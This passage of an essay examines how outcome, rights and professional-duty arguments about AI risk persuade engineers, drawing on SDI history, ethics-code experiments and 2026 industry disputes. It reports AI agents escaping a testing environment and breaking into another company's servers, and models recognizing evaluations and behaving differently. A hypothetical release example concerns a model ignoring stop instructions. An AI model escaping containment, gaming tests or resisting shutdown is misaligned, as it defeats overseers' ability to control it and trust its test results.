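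The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating it a supply-chain risk in March, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved elsewhere by September. A federal judge ruled in August that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation in September by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

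These events show that a specific limit can attract hundreds of signatures from staff at leading AI companies in less than two weeks. They are much weaker evidence that the language of rights persuaded anyone. Signers may have wanted to support a company under government pressure, or may have disliked the administration or the military. Those who signed the February letter were also asking leaders to continue refusing, which is easier to support than a new sacrifice. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in which they mainly argued that punishing the company would harm American competitiveness. That argument is based on outcomes, though it may be a sensible one to make in court.

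The different results at Google in 2018 and 2026 also suggest that wording wasn't decisive. Both campaigns asked the company to stay out of certain military work altogether, but the 2026 campaign had fewer signers, employees had less leverage, and several competitors had already accepted similar terms. None of the letters asked engineers to accept the consent argument about existential risk, so that argument remains untested.

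### When safety measures have costs

The main weakness of rights-based arguments for engineers is that they give little guidance when a safety measure could itself cause harm. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as taking seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail. Soldiers who depended on such a model would also have a claim to protection. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge's reply that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as that kind of risk. This answers the legal question, but engineers would still have to decide how a model should behave when a refusal could endanger someone.

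Similar conflicts arise in civilian products. A company may have to monitor private conversations to catch people who want help making a weapon. More monitoring protects possible victims but intrudes on everyone else. An engineer can believe in both safety and privacy and still not know how much monitoring to build.

Sometimes no design can satisfy every rights claim. Suppose a lender uses a model to identify applicants who will not repay a loan. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would fail to repay, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In each group, the model flags 80 percent of the applicants who would fail to repay, and 80 percent of those it flags would fail to repay. The groups are equal on those two measures, but the model wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable applicants in group A (20 percent) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5 percent). When repayment rates differ, no useful but imperfect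 model can make all three figures equal across groups, so people who agree on a right to equal treatment must still decide which inequality to accept.

Defenders of rights can reply that engineers often work within fixed constraints. A bridge has to carry a certain load, however much money a weaker design would save, and a program has to fit in the available memory. Engineers are used to finding the best design that meets such requirements, so a moral limit need not seem strange to them. A fixed limit can also save them from rearguing whether to cross it each time a manager finds a new benefit in doing so, though it may make compromise harder.

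The comparison works best when someone has turned the right into a requirement that engineers can test, such as "A person must approve every strike." Even then, a person who approves hundreds of strikes an hour may not be exercising much judgment. Engineers can't test for "Never expose anyone to risk without consent," because every release carries some risk. Even the load requirement for a bridge reflects an earlier decision about how much safety is worth paying for. In the release example, six more months of testing might reduce the risk but would not remove it, so the colleague who appeals to rights would still have to say how much risk is acceptable.

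## Arguments from professional duty

Engineers already have working standards for acceptable risk. They test a product before releasing it, design a bridge to carry well over its expected load, tell customers about known faults and refuse to certify what they can't vouch for. The professional-ethics argument is that they should hold AI models to the same standards.

### How the argument works

In the release example, the argument has three premises:

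1. A competent engineer does not approve a system that could seriously harm the public without good evidence that it is safe.
2. This model could seriously harm the public.
3. The company does not have good evidence that it is safe.

Only the first premise is about ethics, and most engineers probably accepted something like it, for whatever reason, before they ever thought about AI.

The other two premises are factual, and an engineer who trusts the company's tests will reject the third. Engineers are more likely to dispute these premises than to deny that they have any responsibility, since 77 percent of the experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

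The professional version of the argument also shifts the burden of proof from the colleague to the company. In the outcome-based version, the colleague has to show that waiting would prevent more expected loss than it causes, which is hard when the only test was inconclusive. In the professional version, the company has to show that the model is safe, so an inconclusive test is enough to justify waiting.

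Professional codes state the first premise explicitly. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells American engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". According to the short version of the software engineering code from the ACM and IEEE-CS, aspirations without details "can become high sounding but empty". The full version provides details, including that engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and should disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities.

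Under the ACM's code, revised in 2018, developers should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either keep reassessing the risks while people use it or not deploy it. This doesn't settle the release example, because the company could promise to watch the model closely after release. The colleague would have to reply that reassessment helps only if people can still correct the model, and the test of whether they can was inconclusive.

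### Software that nobody could test

David Parnas, an engineer and computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made this kind of argument very publicly in 1985. Two years earlier, President Reagan had asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was supposed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons. The program's managers appointed Parnas, who had worked on software for American military aircraft for more than eight years, to a panel on the computing problems and paid him $1,000 a day. He attended one meeting, thought about the problem and resigned on June 28, enclosing several short papers that explained why.

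Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, started from a difference between software and older engineering products. Small changes in the load on a bridge normally cause small changes in how it bends, so engineers can test a few loads and work out the rest. In software, one small change can produce completely different behavior, and there are far too many possible states to check. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

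Programmers usually test software in realistic conditions and fix whatever goes wrong in use. Parnas argued that neither was possible for missile defense. The software's correct behavior depended on enemy weapons and decoys that the programmers might not see until the attack. The only fully realistic test would be a nuclear war, and the attack might be over in half an hour, leaving no time for debugging. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

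In his resignation letter (copy in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)*), Parnas draws two duties from this technical conclusion, honest work and candor. He could not "in good conscience" accept more money for panel work he thought was useless. And because the President had asked scientists for something they could not provide, he wrote that "it is our duty, as scientists and engineers" to say so, and that the public should know too.

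Neither duty depends on whether missile defense is a good idea. Parnas pointed out that he had never objected to defense work and said that his conclusions were not political. Someone who badly wanted a shield against Soviet missiles had as much reason as anyone to want to know that it couldn't be trusted.

Parnas's 1985 argument does not depend on political objections, though he had some by 1987. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he called nuclear weapons immoral and said that SDI would encourage other countries to build more of them. He may have left these objections out of his letter, or he may have arrived at them later, since he also said that SDI had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself".

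### How his colleagues answered

The public replies mostly disputed the facts. James Offutt, the official who received the letter, told the New York Times it was "probably true" that existing programming methods would not be reliable enough, but said that SDI was a research program meant to find better methods and that simulations could test the software (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). Others told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had judged an undeveloped idea too hastily (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, said he was not convinced that the software was either feasible or infeasible.

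Seitz debated Parnas at MIT later that year and argued that the system was feasible. He said designers could make it reliable by dividing it into modules and arranging them in a hierarchy. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), an article about teaching the debate to students, summarizes it in admittedly oversimplified form, with Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". Bowyer thinks Parnas had the better technical argument, because Seitz never really explained how anyone would know that the system worked.

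The harshest reply came from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) compared SDI to the software behind AT&T's telephone network. The telephone software had 50 million lines of code, while SDI was expected to need 6 to 10 million instructions. According to McCarthy, the telephone software had worked well from the moment AT&T switched it on. He added that programmers could mathematically prove parts of the SDI software correct and simulate battles more demanding than a real attack.

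The comparison with the telephone network is weaker than it looks, because callers don't design their calls to defeat the network and engineers can repair it while it is running. Bowyer compares SDI with five other complex systems, including telephone switching, the space shuttle and a nuclear power plant, on six properties that make software hard to design and test. Only SDI fully has all six. Simulated battles would help with testing, but programmers can simulate only the enemy tricks they have thought of.

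The two sides also questioned each other's motives. McCarthy accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. Parnas had written in his letter that the program's supporters saw a "pot of gold", and he later said that scientists who privately doubted SDI had told him it was good for their laboratories. So an appeal to professional standards does not keep motives out of an argument, even when the speaker says politics has nothing to do with it.

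Supporters of SDI also kept using the language of duty. Two years later, Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and his critic Parnas jointly published *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (Cohen and Parnas, 1987).

Nobody measured how many engineers Parnas persuaded, but he did not persuade his fellow panelists Seitz and Cohen, who knew the problem well. In 1986, a member of the American Physical Society proposed that the society declare its "responsibility to warn the public". But the proposed statement, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, also accused anyone who promised an invincible shield of taking part in a "scientific hoax", which is much more hostile than saying that nobody could test the software.

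A person could also accept everything Parnas said about software and still support SDI. Bowyer notes that some of Reagan's defenders credit the program with helping to break up the Soviet Union, whether or not it could have worked. An AI executive might similarly agree that nobody can show a new model is controllable and release it anyway, because a rival is about to release something worse. People are therefore more likely to accept a duty to report test results honestly than a duty to stop.

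### Whether reading a code changes decisions

If engineers already accept professional standards, reminding them of those standards might change what they do. McNamara and colleagues tested this on their 105 developers and on 63 students. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers randomly assigned 49 of the developers to read a short version of the ACM code, with the option to open the full one. The other 56 learned only that the company valued strong ethical standards.

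Everyone then read 11 descriptions of ethical problems in random order. Most came from questions programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each problem, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either developers or students.

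Two of the problems resembled real scandals. One was based on Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only when it detected an inspection. The other involved copying work data, as in a dispute between Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo.

| What the developer would do | Read the ACM code | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
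| Copy work data to a personal drive | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

In the first row, about two in five experienced developers said they would write the cheating software, whether or not they had read the code of ethics. That is alarming, but it may overstate how many would do so, because the descriptions were short and offered only two possible actions.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, because with groups of this size it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a question like the first. It also recorded only what participants said they would do. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other occupations that found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code of ethics, and a couple that found no significant effect.

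Of the 105 developers, 100 thought ethical behavior was important for an organization's success, but only 39 already knew that the ACM had a code of ethics. Engineers may accept a general duty to the public without recognizing any particular document as its source. If so, quoting a clause number probably won't persuade them, and asking "Would you sign off on this?" might work better.

An example of engineers failing the public may persuade people more than a statement of principle. When the researchers asked students whether they had recognized any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not randomly decide who knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more careful or better at guessing the approved answer. Only one professional mentioned the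 scandal, so the study can't show whether the same pattern holds for experienced developers.

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required authors to include a statement about the ethical aspects of their work and its possible effects on society, though they could say that the question did not apply. Some researchers welcomed the requirement, while others complained that it forced them to speculate about matters outside their expertise, particularly when their work was theoretical. The following year, NeurIPS dropped the separate statement and moved the subject to a longer checklist.

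This is weak evidence about professional duty, because authors mostly had to predict consequences in their statements. They could write a thoughtful paragraph about possible misuse without testing anything, disclosing a fault or withholding a result. The rule also applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether it changed anyone's research.

### Engineers without licenses

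In many countries, a licensed engineer has to approve certain designs, such as those for large buildings, and can lose the license for approving an unsafe one. But Parnas (1994) observed in *Professional responsibilities of software engineers* that people often enter software engineering without an engineering education or professional registration. AI engineers generally don't need a license either.

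A license protects the engineer as well as the public. When a manager demands a signature, a licensed engineer can answer that signing would end their career, or that of anyone else qualified to sign. An AI engineer who refuses to approve a release is only expressing an opinion, and the manager can ask somebody else. In the release example, the colleague says that a competent engineer does not sign off on such a system, but the company may not need anyone's signature.

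Responsibility is also hard to locate. Hundreds of people may work on a model, so the engineer who prepared part of the training data can say that the testers were responsible for safety, and the testers can say that management made the decision. The philosopher Michael Davis considers this argument from "many hands" a fallacy. He argues that the number of people involved doesn't settle who is responsible, because people can decide to take responsibility, as engineers often have. That is a good reply to the claim that nobody can be responsible for a model, but it won't make anyone take responsibility. In a study of computer misuse that McNamara and colleagues cite, employees' tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect than codes of conduct.

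Even an engineer who takes responsibility has duties to several groups. *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) lists clients, employers, other professionals and the public. These duties rarely conflict at first, because an engineer who reports a danger to a manager serves both the employer and the public. The conflict starts when the manager does nothing, because warning the public may then mean revealing the employer's secrets. Software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections to the cheating software with management but did not take them to the authorities.

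### The cost of speaking up

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for protection for workers who raise concerns about AI risks, according to The Hill. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws cover illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support open criticism.

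The signers ask for a procedure, so engineers can support the letter without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. An engineer who expects no catastrophe may still want colleagues to be free to report one. But the small number of signers shows how hard it can be to act on such a duty. Only seven of the 13 gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, and the signers wrote that some of them feared retaliation.

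A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how both sides can appeal to professional standards. In July, the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

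Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They argued mainly from what their job required. They wrote that people who work on safety see risks first and need outside experts to help address them, so the freedom to consult those experts is "an essential safety mechanism". They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside groups, avoid making its models harder to monitor and keep its promise to admit outside auditors.

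They also gave their own accounts of the dismissals:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that "Talking to METR was my job."
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting work, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.
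- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The letter says that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

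Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. Engineers have a professional duty both to keep an employer's secrets and to be candid with an auditor, so one who believes in professional standards could side with either party, depending on what the three shared and what the rules were at the time.

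The effect on the engineers who remain may not depend much on who was right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An engineer unsure of the line might agree completely with an appeal to duty and still not act on it.

The risk of dissenting depends on a person's job. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out, but to his surprise he did not, and he also had a separate salary as a professor. A scientist who resigned from an SDI contractor in 1987 to criticize the program wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*, published in The Scientist, that the decision had "profoundly affected me, my family, and my career". Most employees of AI companies are in a position closer to that scientist's than to Parnas's.

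### When a catastrophe sounds like a bug

Some people who worry about existential risk might object to professional language because it makes the danger sound ordinary. Software companies routinely record faults, rank them by urgency, and release products before fixing them all. If an engineer describes a possible loss of control as an unresolved test result, it may end up on the same list as minor faults such as a slow-loading menu.

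The replies to Parnas show how this can happen. McCarthy ended his letter by saying that the computer problems in SDI, like its other scientific and engineering problems, were "likely to be challenging". That description would fit almost any large software project, and it leaves out Parnas's worry that the system's first real test would be a nuclear attack.

But professional standards require much more evidence for an aircraft's controls than for a photo app, because the consequences of failure are worse. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, they need about 3 million tests without a failure. At that rate, a model that people use a billion times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. That may be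 tolerable if the failures are wrong answers about train times, but not if they are attempts to escape human control.

Even 3 million clean tests would be worth little if the system behaved differently outside tests. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's cars to do this. AI models have begun to recognize when researchers are evaluating them, and Balesni was among the first to notice. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its results could be as misleading as the cars' were, even though no engineer intended it. Any engineer who has relied on a test can see why that would be serious without first accepting a theory about the value of future lives.

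Professional language can describe an extraordinary danger, but the speaker has to state the consequence. The colleague in the release example could report that "the shutdown evaluation is still open" or that "we don't know whether we can turn this off". Both statements are accurate, but a busy manager could easily mistake the first for a scheduling problem.

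## How moral language makes compromise harder

The colleague could make the danger harder to overlook by saying that the release would be wrong. Engineers who agree may then start to see the delay as a moral issue, a shift psychologists call moralization. People tend to bargain less over views they have moralized, which could be a problem for a team that disagrees about how much testing is enough.

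### Surveillance cameras and hiring software

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments with American adults, which Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*. The first was about crime-surveillance technology, and the other two were about algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire. Everyone read a neutral description of the technology, and all but one group also read about its drawbacks, with a factual example.

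The messages described the drawbacks in either moral or nonmoral terms. One moral message about surveillance used words such as "harm", "misuse" and "damage", and another used "intrusive" and "violating freedom". The moral message about hiring used "immoral", "harmful" and "bias". The nonmoral messages described the technology as "costly" and "unfeasible".

Participants then rated their support for the technology. They also rated how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. The table shows how each message changed these ratings compared with the neutral description, in standard deviations.

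| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Hiring (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and nonmoral messages were about equally persuasive. But the moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction and the cost messages weakened it, although the weakening in the surveillance experiment (−0.10) could be due to chance. The effects were largest in the last experiment, perhaps because participants in the other two had already stated an opinion a week earlier.

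The harm message led people to see the issue in moral terms at least as much as the liberty message did, so the effect isn't limited to the language of rights, even though people often treat rights as fixed limits. An engineer who switches from talking about consent to talking about lives lost is still using moral language, and shouldn't expect colleagues to become more flexible.

The messages also presented different facts, some about discrimination and others about wasted money, so the experiments can't show what would happen if two speakers gave different moral reasons for the same fact.

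The researchers looked for emotions that might explain the results. In both hiring experiments, people who read the moral message felt more anger and disgust than those who read the neutral description, while people who read the cost message did not. Moral conviction was associated with disgust in both experiments but with anger in only one. This analysis was exploratory, so it doesn't establish that disgust causes moralization.

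### Splitting the money with an opponent

The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants rated two candidates for mayor who shared their position on the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that didn't support that position, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants also said how willing they would be to work with two managers who differed in the same way.

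Then they played a game for real money. Each participant chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to no use, and was told that their partner held the opposite view. They reached a deal only if both chose the same policy, and that policy determined how they split the money. The share a participant was willing to give their partner measured how far they would compromise.

People who had read the moral message offered their opponents less than people who had read the neutral description (*d* = 0.16). The effect is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the moral message would be less generous about 55 percent of the time. Readers of the moral message also gave more support to the uncompromising candidate (*d* = 0.22). The clearest result was that they were less willing to work with the flexible manager than people who had read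 about cost were (*d* = 0.25).

The researchers compared the moral message with one of the others seven times across these measures. Every difference was in the direction they had predicted. Five were statistically significant, but three of those only barely, so the experiment is worth repeating. The researchers also measured everything soon after participants read the message, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

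Talking about cost did not make people more willing to compromise than the neutral description did, perhaps because it also made them more certain of their views (*d* = 0.20) and made those views more extreme (*d* = 0.44). So a speaker who avoids moral language may avoid making the audience less willing to compromise, but can't count on increasing that willingness.

### Arguing from the other side's values

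Another approach is to keep the moral language but appeal to values the audience already holds, which psychologists call moral reframing. It often draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral beliefs rest on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to put more weight on the first two than conservatives do, and less on the other three.

In the best-known experiments, published in 2013 and 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested messages on conservatives. The 2013 message was about pollution and the need to purify the environment. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) reports that it raised conservatives' support for environmental protection to about the level of liberals'. The 2015 message described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans", and it changed some conservatives' opinions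 on same-sex marriage.

When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write a message to persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10 percent appealed to their opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla made this easier by offering 249 American liberals two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience. Seventy-three percent chose the one written in conservative terms, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who rejected it wanted to be true to their own beliefs, and even people who chose it tended to feel better about the liberal message. A safety researcher who cares most about future generations might feel a similar discomfort when arguing only from product reliability.

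The technique doesn't always work. *Green and Good?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 715 American adults read either a control message or a climate message based on one of the five concerns. Matching the message to a reader's values did not increase support for climate policies or the reader's rating of the message's effectiveness. Messages that didn't match received lower ratings. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also expected matching to help in their surveillance experiment, but it did not.

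Feinberg and Willer suggest that earlier failures of this kind may have happened because the messages were badly written. They think a reframed message has to stir the right moral emotions and sound right to its audience. That could well be true, but it makes the technique less useful, because a speaker may not find out whether a message sounds right until after delivering it.

It is also uncertain how much harm mismatched messages do. The AI Impacts poll showed that readers' ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, so the mismatched messages did not necessarily backfire. The climate researchers found no evidence that matched messages made people more hostile to those who disagreed. This is mildly reassuring about moral language, but they did not measure compromise.

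None of these studies tested engineers. Addressing a whole engineering team poses a further problem, because its members hold different values and a message built on only one value won't appeal to everyone.

### People who oppose AI whatever its benefits

Some people have already moralized AI itself. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralized AI about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified organisms. In surveys of representative samples of Americans, between 6 and 44 percent opposed AI outright, depending on the use.

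Most of those opponents gave answers typical of a moral conviction. They said they would still object if the benefits were large, objected to even a small amount of the activity, and thought it wrong everywhere. In an earlier version of the paper, this disregard for risks and benefits was common among opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but not among opponents of the fourth use studied.

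People who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize others too, which the researchers interpret as a general moral feeling about AI. But when these people explained their opposition, they usually gave practical reasons. Answering those reasons may therefore not end their opposition.

The researchers later invited some participants back, 75 or 573 days after the survey, to do a task in which using AI would have helped them. People whose moralization score had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less. This is stronger evidence than the survey answers, because people can easily say that nothing would change their minds and then act differently. But it doesn't show that moral feeling caused the reluctance, since people who distrust AI companies, for example, might both moralize AI and avoid it.

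This is compatible with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that perceived risks and benefits help predict how acceptable people find a use of AI, because disliking AI could make its risks look larger and its benefits smaller.

Oldemburgo de Mello has since written about how this affects public debate, in the essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). In a follow-up, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing to weigh AI's benefits could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what we know about AI. A critic might answer that if a use of AI is wrong whatever its benefits, there is little point in discussing those benefits.

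Engineers who build AI are unlikely to oppose it outright, so these percentages are weak evidence about their views. They could just as easily hold moral convictions that favor faster development. An engineer who believes that patients die because of every month of delay may be as hard to persuade as someone who thinks AI art is wrong.

### A team that has to choose a number

Nobody appears to have tested how moral language affects an engineering team deciding whether to delay a release. These results come from studies of the public and may not apply to such a team, because colleagues may bargain more easily than strangers do.

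Suppose the team in the release example agrees to more testing and has to decide how often the model may ignore an instruction to stop. One engineer would accept 1 failure in 100 trials and another 1 in 1,000. They can argue about how much damage a failure would do, settle on a number in between and start testing. A third engineer thinks it would be wrong to release a model with any chance of failure. Testing can't satisfy this person, because tests can't rule out every failure.

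The others may then stop trying to satisfy the third engineer. If everyone has to approve the release, that engineer's refusal will delay it. If not, and the team can't agree on a limit, management may release the model on schedule with no limit at all, which would be worse for the engineer than the weak standard they rejected.

Moral conviction can also make it harder to agree on a procedure. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with strong moral convictions had more trouble identifying a way to resolve a dispute. *Green and Good?* describes another experiment, in which members of groups that disagreed while discussing a moral issue felt less goodwill toward each other afterward than members of groups that agreed. Losing goodwill matters for a team that argues about whether a release is immoral, because its members still have to run the next round of tests together.

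Once the team has chosen a limit, though, firmness becomes more useful. Say the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, and a week before launch the model fails twice in 1,000 trials. A manager could argue that the difference is trivial. If the team doubles the limit each time this happens, by the fifth launch it will accept 32 failures in 1,000, although no single concession seemed large. An engineer who believes it is wrong to break an agreed safety limit would object the first time.

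Earlier research cited by Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggests that people with moralized attitudes are harder to persuade and more likely to join in collective action. Being hard to persuade is a drawback when a colleague has found a real flaw in the test, but it helps when a manager's only argument is a deadline. Collective action matters because a company can replace one engineer who refuses much more easily than it can replace twenty.

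Some requests leave no room for a sensible compromise. If a manager asks the team to hide failed tests, hiding only half of them is no solution. An engineer who regards honest reporting as a moral duty is probably safer in such cases than one who weighs the pros and cons each time.

This suggests that a team should discuss the limit in terms of failure rates, consequences and the downsides of delay, and only then treat keeping to it as a duty. The members wouldn't have to agree on why the limit matters. They might become attached to a bad test, so they should also decide in advance who can change the limit and what evidence would justify a change. They should allow one if there is proof that the model recognized the test, but not to meet a launch date.

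## Campaigns that lost engineers they hoped to win

A public campaign about AI risk has to reach thousands of engineers with the same few sentences. Several such campaigns have drawn angry replies from technical people. Some of the replies attacked talk of extinction, but they don't by themselves show that the talk backfired.

### What would show backfire

The best evidence that a campaign backfired would be a drop in support among engineers who heard its message, compared with similar engineers who did not. Weaker evidence would be opposition provoked by the wording, from people who would otherwise have supported the request or stayed out of the argument.

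An angry reply doesn't show that a campaign lost an engineer, because the engineer may have held the same view for years. Indifference doesn't show it either. Trippenbach and colleagues write that communication about existential risk has not led to "sustained mobilization" of the public, but failing to persuade people is different from driving them away. Field came closest to measuring backfire among technical people, and found no drop in AI experts' concern after the readings.

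Even when engineers do oppose a campaign, its moral framing may not be the reason. They may object to the framing, the factual claim, the speaker or the policy. The best clue to the cause is how they respond when one of these changes and the others stay roughly the same.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies.

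The letter contained all three kinds of moral argument. The question of whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization" is about outcomes. The demand that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions resembles the argument from consent and public authority. A professional engineer might make the complaint that not even the creators of these systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. The reaction to the letter is therefore weak evidence about any single frame.

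Many early signers had their own reasons for signing the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic view. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

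Some of them talked like Parnas. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the industry's approach "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, said that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge don't just build one and let the public try it. James Koppel, who trains professional software engineers, argued from outcomes instead. He thought even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

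Only about a quarter of the people the students contacted replied, and the study didn't include people who refused to sign. The interviews therefore can't show how many engineers the letter put off, but they show that technical people will sign a warning even when they doubt its main argument.

The best-known objection came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". They argued in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters'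 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

This objection is partly based on rights, since someone whom an AI system has wronged today still has a complaint even if AI might cause greater harm in the future.

Their reply is the closest this episode comes to opposition centered on the letter's wording. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognize it. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, and they objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds" (Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

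However, they also disputed nearly everything else. Mitchell said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She was objecting to the letter's factual claims, its policy and the institute behind it. Gebru had also criticized effective altruism's influence on AI safety the previous year, so the letter probably exposed an existing disagreement. The four still supported the recommendations they liked.

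Other critics accepted the letter's warning but objected to the pause. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, wrote that the letter correctly identified several risks, including loss of control. But he thought a pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up, and noted that some of those competitors employed people who had signed the letter. His objection was to who would benefit from the pause, so a different moral argument would not have won him over.

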